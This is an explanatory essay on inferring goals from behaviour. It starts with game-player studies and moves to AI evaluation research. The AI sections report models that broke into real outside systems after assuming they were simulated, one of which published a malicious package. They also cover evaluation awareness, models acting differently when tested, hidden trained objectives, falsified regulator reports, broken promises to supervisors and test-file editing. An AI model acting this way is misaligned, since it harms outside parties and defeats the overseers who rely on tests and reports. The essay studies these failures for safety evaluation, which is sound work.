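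Several groups have designed games to measure honesty-humility, the tendency to be sincere and fair and to care little about status and luxury. Questionnaires are an awkward way to measure it, since a dishonest person can claim to be honest. *Gamified Personality Assessment* reports that choices in a virtual environment revealed the trait with "at least modest validity" and remained related to it even when people were told to fake. In *Construct validity of a personality assessment game in a simulated selection situation*, Barends and de Vries ran two experiments with a game built to measure the trait. Scores were no different when people played as if they were applying for a job.

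Stronger evidence would come from behavior outside the game. In two studies with 116 and 287 people, scores in a game called Building Docks correlated with self-reported honesty-humility. In the larger study, the scores also improved on the questionnaire's predictions of who would cheat for money, but not on its predictions of misconduct at work. Results for other traits are mixed. The systematic review *Game-related assessments for personnel selection* reports good agreement with a conventional personality questionnaire for one picture-based test, but only modest agreement for a text-based game.

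### Five rules for a fair choice

Suppose the studio wants to learn whether Mara cares more about Tomas's company or about treasure. It writes a quest in which the road forks, with Tomas going down one path and a chest on the other. Several things could make her choice misleading, and the studio can guard against each.

Both paths should take the same time and use up the same supplies. If the path to the chest takes three minutes longer, Mara may go with Tomas to avoid the extra walking. Choosing one path should also mean giving up the other. If she can open the chest and then catch up with Tomas, her choice shows very little about which she prefers.

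*Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* compares one game in which people share their own money and another in which they can increase a partner's payment for free. People high in honesty-humility gave more than others in the first game but not in the second, so an experiment that used only the second game would have missed the difference.

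Once the two paths are equally long, the studio can lengthen one to see how strong the preference is, much as Amin and Singh do with gambles. If Mara picks the chest when the paths are equal but goes with Tomas as soon as the chest is two minutes further away, she values the chest over his company by about two minutes of walking.

**Equal difficulty.** If a monster guards the chest and Mara has lost to it before, she may avoid that path because she expects to lose again. The studio would mistake a lack of ability or confidence for a preference. To prevent this, the studio can let her try each path separately beforehand and use only fights she wins easily.

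**Swapped positions.** Some players tend to turn right. Suppose a player who cares about neither Tomas nor treasure turns right 70% of the time. If the chest is always on the right, this player will choose it about 14 times out of 20 and look like a treasure hunter. If the chest is on the right in ten forks and on the left in the other ten, the player will choose it about 7 + 3 = 10 times, which correctly suggests no preference. The same applies to the order of options in a menu or lines in a dialogue.

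Mara may open chests because she likes opening things. The studio can test this with a control, the same fork with a chest that is visibly empty, like the bubbles that earn no points. If she goes to the full chest in seven forks out of ten and to the empty one in six, the treasure explains very little of her behavior. A version of the fork without Tomas would show whether she just likes the scenery on his path.

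**Repetition in varied settings.** A single choice may be a slip or a response to something new, so the choice should be repeated in different settings. Even ten choices leave some doubt, since a player with no preference will go with Tomas at least eight times out of ten about 5% of the time. Building the same fork fifty times would measure very precisely what Mara does there, but only there, and she would soon notice that someone is testing her. An evaluator can rerun an AI agent from the same starting point without this problem, but would still learn only about that one task.

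The studio should therefore change every detail that isn't supposed to affect Mara's choice. It can replace the forest with a harbor, the chest with a rare ore, and the quest with a free evening. It should also vary the story, because at one fork she may stay with a companion only because she is playing a loyal knight. It can also replace Tomas with other friends. If she follows Tomas everywhere but lets the others walk off alone, the studio was wrong to label her preference "company".

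## When the player or model knows it is a test

Suppose Mara notices that the game keeps sending her to forks with a friend on one side and a chest on the other. She may start going with Tomas because she thinks the studio is scoring her loyalty. Or she may take the chest because she thinks it's only an experiment and Tomas won't mind. Her choices now partly reflect what she thinks the test is for.

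Even players who don't suspect they are being tested know they are in a game, where robbing a shopkeeper hurts no real person. Before inferring values from their moral choices, an analyst needs to know to what extent people play as themselves rather than as a character.

### Good first, evil later

In *Mirrored Morality*, Weaver and Lewis (2012) had 75 people fill in a questionnaire about their moral values and then play the first act of Fallout 3, a role-playing game set after a nuclear war. They recorded the play, classified the moral decisions, and asked the players about their feelings and reasons. Most players made moral decisions and treated the game's characters much as they would treat people, and their questionnaire answers predicted some of the differences between players. Those who behaved badly felt guiltier but didn't enjoy the game any less.

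A minority of players explained their choices as strategy. In Popular Science's *GameSci* (2012), Weaver describes the people who played immorally as experienced players who chose whatever made their character stronger. If one of them kills a character for money, the log is weak evidence that the player is callous.

Good deeds are ambiguous too. As The Conversation points out, Fallout 3 notifies players when they gain or lose "karma", which affects how helpful other characters are. A player may help a stranger out of kindness, for the karma, or because she has decided to play a saint. Most of Weaver and Lewis's players gave moral reasons for their choices, but people may prefer to give such reasons even when they had others.

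The same person can also play the same game in opposite ways. Lange (2014), in *YOU’RE JUST GONNA BE NICE*, surveyed 1,067 players about games that offer a good and an evil path:

| Playthrough | Good | Evil | Neutral or choice by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only one (39% of players) | 59% | 5% | 39% |
| The first of several (60% of players) | 63% | 9% | 27% |
| The second | 16% | 49% | 35% |

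(The first row adds up to 103% in the original.) Among players who play only once, 65% said they always or usually do what they would do in real life. Among those who play twice, 80% said this about their first playthrough. Many of them replay to see what they missed, so an evil second playthrough is better evidence of curiosity than of cruelty.

Telemetry that ignores the order of playthroughs would hide the difference between first and second ones. If everyone who replays does so only once, Lange's figures imply that 7% of first playthroughs are evil and 49% of second ones. A studio that counted all playthroughs together would see only the combined rate of 23%.

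These are self-reports by volunteers, 88% of them men. Only 1% said they leave such games unfinished, although Lange cites a figure that 42% of Mass Effect 3 players finished it. The general preference for good also appears in game data. *Morality Meters and Their Impacts on Moral Choices in Videogames* (Formosa, Ryan and colleagues, 2021) cites records from Mass Effect 3 in which 64.5% of players chose the heroic path and 35.5% the ruthless one.

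### Playing for the score

Formosa, Ryan and their team built The Great Fire, a game in which they could change what the score rewards. The player is an usher in a 1940s cinema who has to deal with a psychopath bent on revenge. Seven choices each move a visible meter by 15 points towards Good or Evil. In one version, the choices are labeled as most people would label them, so kicking a harmless dog is "+15 Evil". The other version swaps the labels, so the same kick is "+15 Good".

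Formosa and colleagues report that the labels clearly affected the choices of 89 players (p < 0.001). Players with the ordinary labels more often chose what most people find right. So some of what a game records as morality is a response to the meter. One of the seven choices was a coin toss, a useful control because any shift towards heads or tails has to come from the label.

According to the summary of research in Thwaites's *Good vs evil* (2023), most players ignore the meter when the moral choice is clear and use it when it isn't, while about 10% will do anything to win.

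A small calculation shows why the swap is informative. Suppose Ana likes dogs and cares a little about points, while Ben cares only about points. Sparing the dog is worth 2 to Ana and 0 to Ben, and the 15 Good points are worth 1 to Ana and 3 to Ben. Under the noisy-choice rule with β = 1, they would spare the dog this often:

| Player | Ordinary labels | No meter | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
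| Ana | 95% | 88% | 73% |
| Ben | 95% | 50% | 5% |

With the ordinary labels, no amount of telemetry can distinguish Ana from Ben, because the score rewards what Ana would do anyway, and Ben follows the scoring rule. An analyst who sees them play under both versions of the labels can work out how much each player cares about the dog and about the label.

A player who gives weight to the label may want the points or may trust the game's judgment of what is right. In interviews with 25 players, Formosa and colleagues found that those with ordinary labels tended to treat the meter as a moral guide, while those with swapped labels tended to treat it as a score.

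### How evaluators look for evaluation awareness

AI models also take tests that reward some answers over others, and they may notice. Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, right or wrong, that it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines it more broadly, as behavior that depends on any cue carrying information about whether a test is going on. This definition includes both a model that changes its behavior strategically and one that merely reacts to unusual formatting, because the two can look the same during the test.

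Evaluators have four main ways to look for it, and Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, used all of them in a recent investigation:

- Read the reasoning that the model writes before it acts.
- Interrupt the run and ask the model whether its situation is real.
- Edit the record so that the situation looks more real or more artificial, then let the model continue from there many times and see what changes.
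- Examine the model's internal activity for signs that it represents the situation as real or as a test.

None of these methods is reliable alone. Models don't write down everything that affects their choices, and their answers depend on how the questions are worded. When evaluators edit a record, the model may continue bad behavior already in it. Tools that translate internal activity into words sometimes produce false details.

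A model's written reasoning is especially weak evidence of whether it suspects a test, because the thought "this is probably a test" is short enough to go unwritten. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, the evaluation organization METR doubted that a model unable to hide complex reasoning would also be unable to hide simple reasoning about being evaluated. METR (2026) later recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

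### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several Claude models treated real computer systems as part of a test. Anthropic analyzed four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and find a piece of secret text. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

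| Model | What it did | How it described its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the public store of Python software; 15 outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down, then broke into an unrelated system | A replica of the internet, until it recognized a real company and stopped |
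| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and downloaded and changed user records | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, tried to quit, then broke into an outside machine | Part of the exercise |

When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July, it attributed them mainly to the models' belief that everything was simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation because it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

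The new analysis found that the models read the evidence selectively. Anthropic showed each output that Mythos 5 had received to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described about 1% of them as real. For the outputs the research model received while testing whether the internet was real, the figures were 66% and 31%.

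The first comparison probably exaggerates the bias. Unlike the copies, Mythos 5 had read a prompt saying that there was no internet access, which is a good reason to expect a simulation. Anthropic also asked the copies directly, whereas the 1% includes only what Mythos 5 volunteered, and Mythos 5 left the question open in 27% of cases. But the prompt doesn't fully excuse the bias, because Mythos 5 treated the security scanners that installed its package as scripted actors and never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

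The stated belief also misled software meant to catch such behavior. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged about half of the actions when it couldn't read Mythos 5's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could.

### Goals or beliefs?

If Mythos 5 acted only because it thought its targets were fake, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Anthropic tested this by editing the record just before the model committed to publishing the package. With stronger signs that the network was real, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it took actions outside its permitted environment about 45% of the time either way.

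When Anthropic instead added a line stating that the host was on the live internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it. So Mythos 5 wasn't indifferent to whether its targets were real.

It seems to have accepted some risk of real harm in order to finish. How much is hard to say. Suppose finishing the task is worth G to the model, real harm costs it H, and it gives a probability p that its targets are real. It will go ahead if

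G > p × H

What we can infer about a model's goal when it goes ahead with a possibly harmful task depends on how likely it thinks the situation is to be real, which nobody can observe directly. If it goes ahead believing the probability is 90%, finishing the task must be worth at least 90% as much to it as avoiding the harm. If it believes the probability is 5%, we learn only that finishing is worth at least 5% as much, which fits a model that cares far more about avoiding the harm. A model that says the situation "might be real" could mean either probability. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the probability at 5%, then lowered it to between 1% and 2% when the questioner asked why it was continuing.

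This calculation also assumes that the belief doesn't depend on what the model wants. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic presented the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. The difference is modest, but it suggests the answers reflect more than the evidence.

For Opus 4.7, the belief that mattered was about permission. These are the shares of reruns in which it went on to interact with the real company's site:

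| Change to the record | Interacted with the site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Registration record of a long-established business | 67% |
| Banner saying that access is not permitted | 23% |
| Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Evidence that it lacked permission changed the model's behavior, but more evidence that the company was real did not, because the model already knew that. This fits a model that is trying to stay within its authority but is wrong about the limits of that authority. But the model was also careless. In reruns, it questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. When Anthropic asked who had authorized an attack on a real company, the model admitted every time that nobody had.

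A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. This difference has little to do with whether the model believed the situation was real. The model seems to have continued partly because it had already started.

The models' behavior also depended on whether they could quit. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it. When Anthropic gave the research model a way to end an impossible task without penalty, it quit in every rerun from around the point where its target had disappeared. If a test has no exit, we can't conclude from its log that a model prefers attacking strangers to stopping.

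Anthropic then built simulated versions of the exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In all of these harmful runs, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as fake in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but thought the people or companies were bots or actors.

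These models were right that the situation was fake, so their conduct resembles that of a player who chooses to be evil on a second playthrough. But a model, unlike a player, can mistake a real situation for a simulated one. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated, and the company suspects that this leads its models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. A model that behaves well only when it thinks the stakes are real can then do harm by mistake, even if it would never do so knowingly.

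### The alignment verifiability result

The opposite mistake worries evaluators more: a model could behave well whenever it detects a test and pursue another goal the rest of the time. Santos-Grueiro's theorem concerns this case. It assumes that:

1. The evaluator observes behavior in a limited set of situations.
2. The agent's policy can depend on cues that a test is going on.
3. There are two possible agents, with different goals or values, that behave identically in all the tested situations and differently in some others.

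If two agents give every action the same probability in every tested situation, they produce every possible test record with the same probability. No behavioral test limited to those situations can therefore tell them apart. This problem differs from that of many reward functions fitting one policy, because here the evaluator doesn't know the whole policy.

The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption. It doesn't use the second, so the theorem also covers agents that never notice a test, as long as they act differently in some situation the evaluator hasn't tested. Evaluation awareness matters because it makes such a difference in behavior more plausible. A single cue could distinguish all the tests from all real use, and adding more tests with the same cue wouldn't solve the problem.

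Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. In testing, blue guardrails always mark the safe route. One agent always tries to avoid the lava, and another does so only when it sees many guardrails. Over 100,000 trials each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When half the layouts had no guardrails, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

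The theorem doesn't establish how likely a real model is to resemble the second agent, and training might favor simpler policies without a special rule for tests. Santos-Grueiro addresses this possibility with an experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. After fine-tuning on roughly 1,500 examples, the model answered "refuse" when the prompt announced an evaluation and "comply" when the prompt announced real use, with no errors on new questions.

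This shows that a model can easily learn such a policy when the training examples require it, but not that the policy would appear without them. The learned rule was also fragile. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, the model gave the intended answer in only 459 of 2,880 cases. It answered "comply" only once in the 1,440 cases meant to signal real use. It had apparently learned to react to particular wording rather than to the idea of being tested, so an evaluator could have exposed this policy by rephrasing the prompt.

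### Making tests harder to recognize

If an agent can't tell tests from real use, it can't behave differently in them. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit for the cases in between:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference between the probability of any kind of action in testing and its probability in real use. The quantity I measures how much the agent's cues reveal about whether it is in testing or real use. It is 0 if they reveal nothing and 0.69 if they always reveal which one it is.

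Suppose tests and real use are equally common, and a cue lets the agent guess correctly 55% of the time. Then I is about 0.005 and V is at most 0.1. An agent that sabotages 2% of its tests could sabotage up to 12% of its real tasks. If the cue is right 75% of the time, the two sabotage rates could differ by up to about 50 percentage points.

Small cues add up in long tasks, and the runs in the four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. If an agent has a hundred independent cues that are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and the largest possible difference is then about 70 points. That difference also depends on what the agent could infer from its cues, which may be more than it writes down.

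Realistic tests are hard to build. Anthropic notes that its simulations may be recognizable as tests because a language model writes the messages from the supposed humans. Evaluators could use real systems instead, but the model could then cause real harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took unauthorized actions.

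Making tests realistic is worth the effort even if a model continues to classify every task as a test. If it treats tests and real tasks alike, its behavior in tests predicts its behavior in real tasks. The evaluator can then estimate how often it will do harm without first determining its goals.

### Evidence from ordinary use and from inside the model

Evaluators can also study records of a model's real use, which don't depend on a test resembling real use. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

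As with Ben's locked doors, the strength of this evidence depends on the number of relevant opportunities. If a model causes no incident in a million independent sessions, the 95% upper limit on the incident rate is about three in a million. But if only a hundred of those sessions gave it a chance to do serious harm unnoticed, the upper limit for sessions of that kind is about 3%.

Incidents can also go unnoticed. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, missed a set of runs that turned out to have had internet access, including the one with the early Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from testing, training and other internal work, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

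The theorem covers only observed behavior, so evidence from inside the model could get around it. Two agents that act identically in every test may still compute their actions differently. Santos-Grueiro recommends using such internal evidence but does not claim that today's tools are good enough.

Anthropic's results support that caution. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. Anthropic used a tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language, and in 44 of these actions (19%), the descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. Using a second tool, Anthropic found that internal signs of words like "probably" and "perhaps" were slightly more common when the model called its environment simulated than in comparable text (11.6% against 8.2%).

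Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model was less sure than it claimed. To interpret the 19%, we would need to know how often the first tool reports a real environment when the model is plainly in a simulation. If that rate is 15%, the result means very little. Even from an accurate reading, the evaluator would learn only what the model believed, which is half of what they need to infer its goal.

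## Experiments that read goals from AI agents' behavior

An inferred goal is most useful if it predicts what an agent will do in situations that were not used to infer it. The Civilization classifiers failed at this when tested on new leaders. Researchers have since tried most of the methods from games on language models, but only some have checked whether the inferred goals predict behavior in new situations.

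### A key that opens nothing

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave a language model a choice much like Mara's fork in the road. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, receives a small maze as text, reasons about it, and moves one square at a time towards a goal square. The researchers added a key in three ways. In one maze, a locked door blocks the route, so the agent needs the key. In another there is no door and the key is useless. In the third, two equally short paths lead to the goal, and a useless key lies on one of them. As a control, they also ran the third maze without the key. Each maze had about 100 runs:

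| Maze | Reached the goal | Moves on a shortest route | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key needed | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Key useless | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17% |
| Two equal paths, key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| Same two paths, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | – |

In the maze with the useless key, 75% of the agent's non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt.

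The first maze shows that the agent knows how to use a key, so a general inability to handle keys can't explain its interest in useless ones. The two equal paths let the agent fetch the key without a detour, which makes the choice fairer. But in all the mazes, the agent may mistakenly believe that it will need the key later, because the instructions explain what keys and doors do. An agent with that belief would behave like one that is simply drawn to keys. Telling the agent that the maze has no doors would help separate these explanations. Replacing the key with a meaningless object would show whether the agent goes for anything that stands out.

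The percentages also need baselines. In an open maze, roughly half of random moves bring the agent closer to any given square, so 75% is higher than chance. But only about 3% of moves were non-optimal, so the 75% is based on few moves. Some of the 17% may be accidents, because the agent picks up the key just by entering its square.

The 67.3% is above the 50% expected by chance, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 76%, but 50% may be the wrong comparison. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the same model favors moving right in a similar maze before it starts reasoning. Its starting probability for the move it finally made was 66% when that move was to the right, but only 14% when it was up or down. If the path with the key often began on the right, this habit alone could explain much of the result.

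The control maze could settle this, but Arghal and colleagues don't report how often the agent took the same path without the key. They report that routes with and without the key overlapped by 65.6% on average, and treat this as a sign that the key changed the agent's behavior. But with two equally good paths, two runs without a key would often differ too. The agent succeeded in about four fewer runs in a hundred with the key, a difference that could easily be chance.

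The goal in the prompt predicted behavior in altered mazes. When the researchers rotated or mirrored a maze, or swapped the start and the goal, the agent's performance didn't change significantly. The evidence that the attraction to keys carries over is weaker, because it comes from two kinds of maze that both used the same object.

Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the model with probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activity. A probe trained on mazes without keys identified the contents of about 70% of the squares. Even in the largest mazes, it placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average. The researchers then checked the agent's mistakes against the map the probe had read out. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on this map.

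This suggests that many mistakes come from an inaccurate internal map of the maze instead of a failure to pursue the goal. But two of the four directions often lead towards a goal, so even a wrong map would make some wrong moves look right by chance. Repeating the comparison with maps from other mazes would show how many. The map also has no category for keys, so it can't explain why the agent went for them. When the researchers altered the internal activity directly, the agent's moves changed only if they altered every layer of the network at once, so the agent may not be using the map in the form the probe reads.

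### Unable or unwilling

If a model builds a poor tower after someone asks for the tallest one possible, it may be bad at measuring blocks or it may not have tried very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these explanations by comparing what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result at full ability − random result)

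A score of 1 means the model fully uses its abilities, even if they are poor, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

In the simplest task, the model has to choose two blocks that make the tallest possible tower. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and every measurement has a typical error of 10%, so measuring each block several times gives a more reliable estimate. To find how tall the tower would be if the model used its full ability, the researchers first ask it only to estimate the height of a block, and record its errors. They then simulate a builder who makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

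Two blocks picked at random from a set of four add up to 15 cm on average, and the tallest two add up to 17 cm. Suppose a model measures the blocks well enough to reach 16.8 cm but only reaches 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15) ÷ (16.8 − 15), or 67%.

All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and noted that it should probably measure again, but went ahead with a poor tower instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the method still applies.

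The goal-directedness score also differs from performance. In another task, the models had to plan two towers of equal height and build them despite random disturbances. GPT-4o was almost perfect when it only had to build a given plan, but it did no better than other models on the whole task, so it scored lower on goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash didn't build perfectly, but they built as well within the whole task as they did separately.

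The scores had some predictive value, because the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test where a tower collapsed and the model could rebuild it or give up. But all the tests used one world of blocks, and Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

The method measures how fully a model pursues the goal in its prompt, and doesn't identify any other goal. A model could score low because its training rewarded short answers or quick completion, and it may be pursuing those aims competently. The method also assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model is careless on both, the method will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness.

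An evaluator could use the same comparison to check whether poor judgment explains why the agent that repairs programs edits correct tests.

### Finding what researchers have hidden

Researchers can plant goals in language models, as game developers do in computer-controlled leaders, and see whether others find them. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) reports that Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a hidden objective into a model and asked separate teams to discover it with prompts and tools for examining the model's internals. But one hidden objective is too few to estimate how often such audits succeed in general.

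*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger collection, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that were each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some of these, such as flattery, show up in many conversations, while others, such as secret loyalty to a country, appear only in certain contexts. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behavior when asked.

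The auditor was itself an AI agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any guess was right. Besides ordinary chat, the auditor could have one extra tool:

| Extra tool | Hidden behavior found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Many answers whose opening words the auditor's side supplies | 51.6% |
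| Many invented user messages, written by the model under audit | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |

For the last three tools, a helper model wrote a large and varied set of prompts. When the auditor wrote the prompts itself, the same techniques were no better than chat. Most tools that examine the model's internals helped little or not at all. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal good evidence without improving the audit, because the auditor didn't use the tool enough, couldn't pick out the relevant evidence, or drew no conclusion from it.

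These rates are hard to interpret because the auditor had ten guesses. An auditor who had never spoken to the model might well list flattery among ten common chatbot faults. The success rate of such lists would be a useful baseline. Success also varied widely between behaviors, which the average doesn't show. With chat alone, the auditor found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17.

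Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior. The best tool found more than 80% of the behaviors in models trained on documents that describe them. It helped much less with models trained on conversations that demonstrate them, and hardly at all after the stronger of two kinds of training not to confess. Starace and Soule's classifiers similarly worked much less well when a different model played the same characters. A goal that a model acquires by accident in ordinary training may be harder to find than a behavior planted in either way.

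Most of the 14 behaviors are closer to play styles than to goals. An auditor who correctly reports that a model flatters people still doesn't know whether it is trying to please them, keep them talking or earn a high rating. Sheshadri and colleagues score auditors' guesses against a description of the planted behavior, so the success rates don't show whether an auditor could predict what the model would do in a new situation.

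An evaluator could also ask the model what its goals are. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which it answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then says truthfully whether its answer was right. They then gave it long tasks with instructions to pursue a second objective, such as sharing the user's location with an outside address, and to keep that objective secret.

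Before the extra training, the model always denied having a secret objective. Afterwards, it almost always admitted to one when it had one and made very few false confessions, raising its F1 score from 0 to 0.98. This is impressive because the training examples contained no secret objectives and the four tasks looked nothing like those examples. Follow-up questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

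However, the objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to report what it had read. It carried out the objective in 45% to 100% of runs, and it confessed to having the objective whether or not it had acted on it. We therefore can't assume the method would reveal a goal that a model picked up in training and may be unable to describe.

### Whose side does the model take?

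Developers train many language models with a grader, an automatic process that scores the models' answers. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, both goals lead to the same actions.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate these two possibilities by changing what the model believes. Their method resembles the swapped labels in The Great Fire, the game in which kicking a dog could earn Good points:

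1. A language model writes thousands of articles, memos and other documents about an imaginary world. In this world the grader prefers one way of writing code, say double quotation marks, and users prefer the opposite, single ones.
2. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies do the same programming tasks.
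4. The researchers compare how often each copy uses double quotation marks.

The first copy will use more double marks than the second if the copies follow the grader, and fewer if they follow the users. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies can't just imitate an example.

Højmark and colleagues use training instead of a line in the prompt partly because a model may recognize such a line as a test. They state both sides' preferences because an earlier version with only one side had failed. There, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law and adopted the style, so its behavior looked like obedience to the law even though its goal was to please the leadership.

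To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it identified the grader and the leadership correctly, but the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader.

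Højmark and colleagues attribute this failure to the model, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader and the training to please users had worked least well. That is plausible, but a method biased towards the grader would produce the same result. Either way, comparing versions of a model is safer than judging one version alone, because a constant bias affects all versions equally. Here, the training to please users did shift the measurements towards users.

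The main experiment makes such a comparison, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in one run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and the law. This increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. Choices between users, leadership and the law changed much less. If later versions were simply better at learning from the documents, we would expect all these differences to grow.

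The researchers also tested a choice that matters more than quotation marks. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can complete its task only by using it. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
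| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Because rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, a difference in percentage points can be misleading when a rate is near either end. The researchers therefore usually compare log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the rate. The difference in log-odds is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one, which supports the same conclusion.

In one run, the late version recalled that the leadership treats broken promises as a serious failure, reasoned that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass, and broke its promise. The researchers picked this example by hand, but the rates show that it wasn't an isolated case.

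In a second test, the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator. Again, beliefs about the grader made a small difference to the early version and a large one to the late version. The tendency to side with the grader therefore appeared in coding style, promises and reports. The falsified reports are better evidence than the promises that this tendency carries over to new situations, because the promise test resembled situations in the training documents.

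Further support comes from two models that another organization, Redwood Research, had trained on programming tasks. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files, as our repair agent might. Højmark and colleagues measured whether these models followed the grader's preference on a minor point of coding style. The difference in favor of the grader rose from 33 points before the training to 86 after it for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents used in the experiment did not mention editing tests, so the measurement picked up something broader than test editing.

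These results don't show why a model follows its grader. Approval may be a goal in itself, or a way to avoid retraining in service of some other goal. Bartle's achievers pose the same problem when they explore a game only to find treasure. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and they don't describe the released model, which, unlike the one tested, had safety training. If the method finds no effect in another model, that also proves little, because the model may have learned the documents without recalling them during the task.

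### Working out the reward from the answers

Inverse reinforcement learning has also reached language models. Developers often train a model with a reward model, which is a program that scores answers roughly as people would rate them. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, try to reconstruct those scores by comparing a model's answers before and after this training. They assume a version of the noisy-choice rule:

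probability after training ∝ probability before training × exp(R ÷ β)

Here R is the reward for an answer, and β now measures how strongly the training holds the model to its old behavior, so a larger β means a smaller change. Suppose β is 1 and training raises the probability of one answer from 5% to 20%, while another answer to the same question stays at 10%. The reward for the first answer must then be ln 4, or about 1.4 points, higher than the reward for the second. This comparison works only for answers to the same question, because the formula leaves an unknown constant for each question.

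Because nobody can calculate the probability of every possible answer in practice, the researchers show a neural network five answers to the same question, one from the trained model and four from the original, and teach it to pick out the trained model's answer. The score it learns to give each answer is the reconstructed reward.

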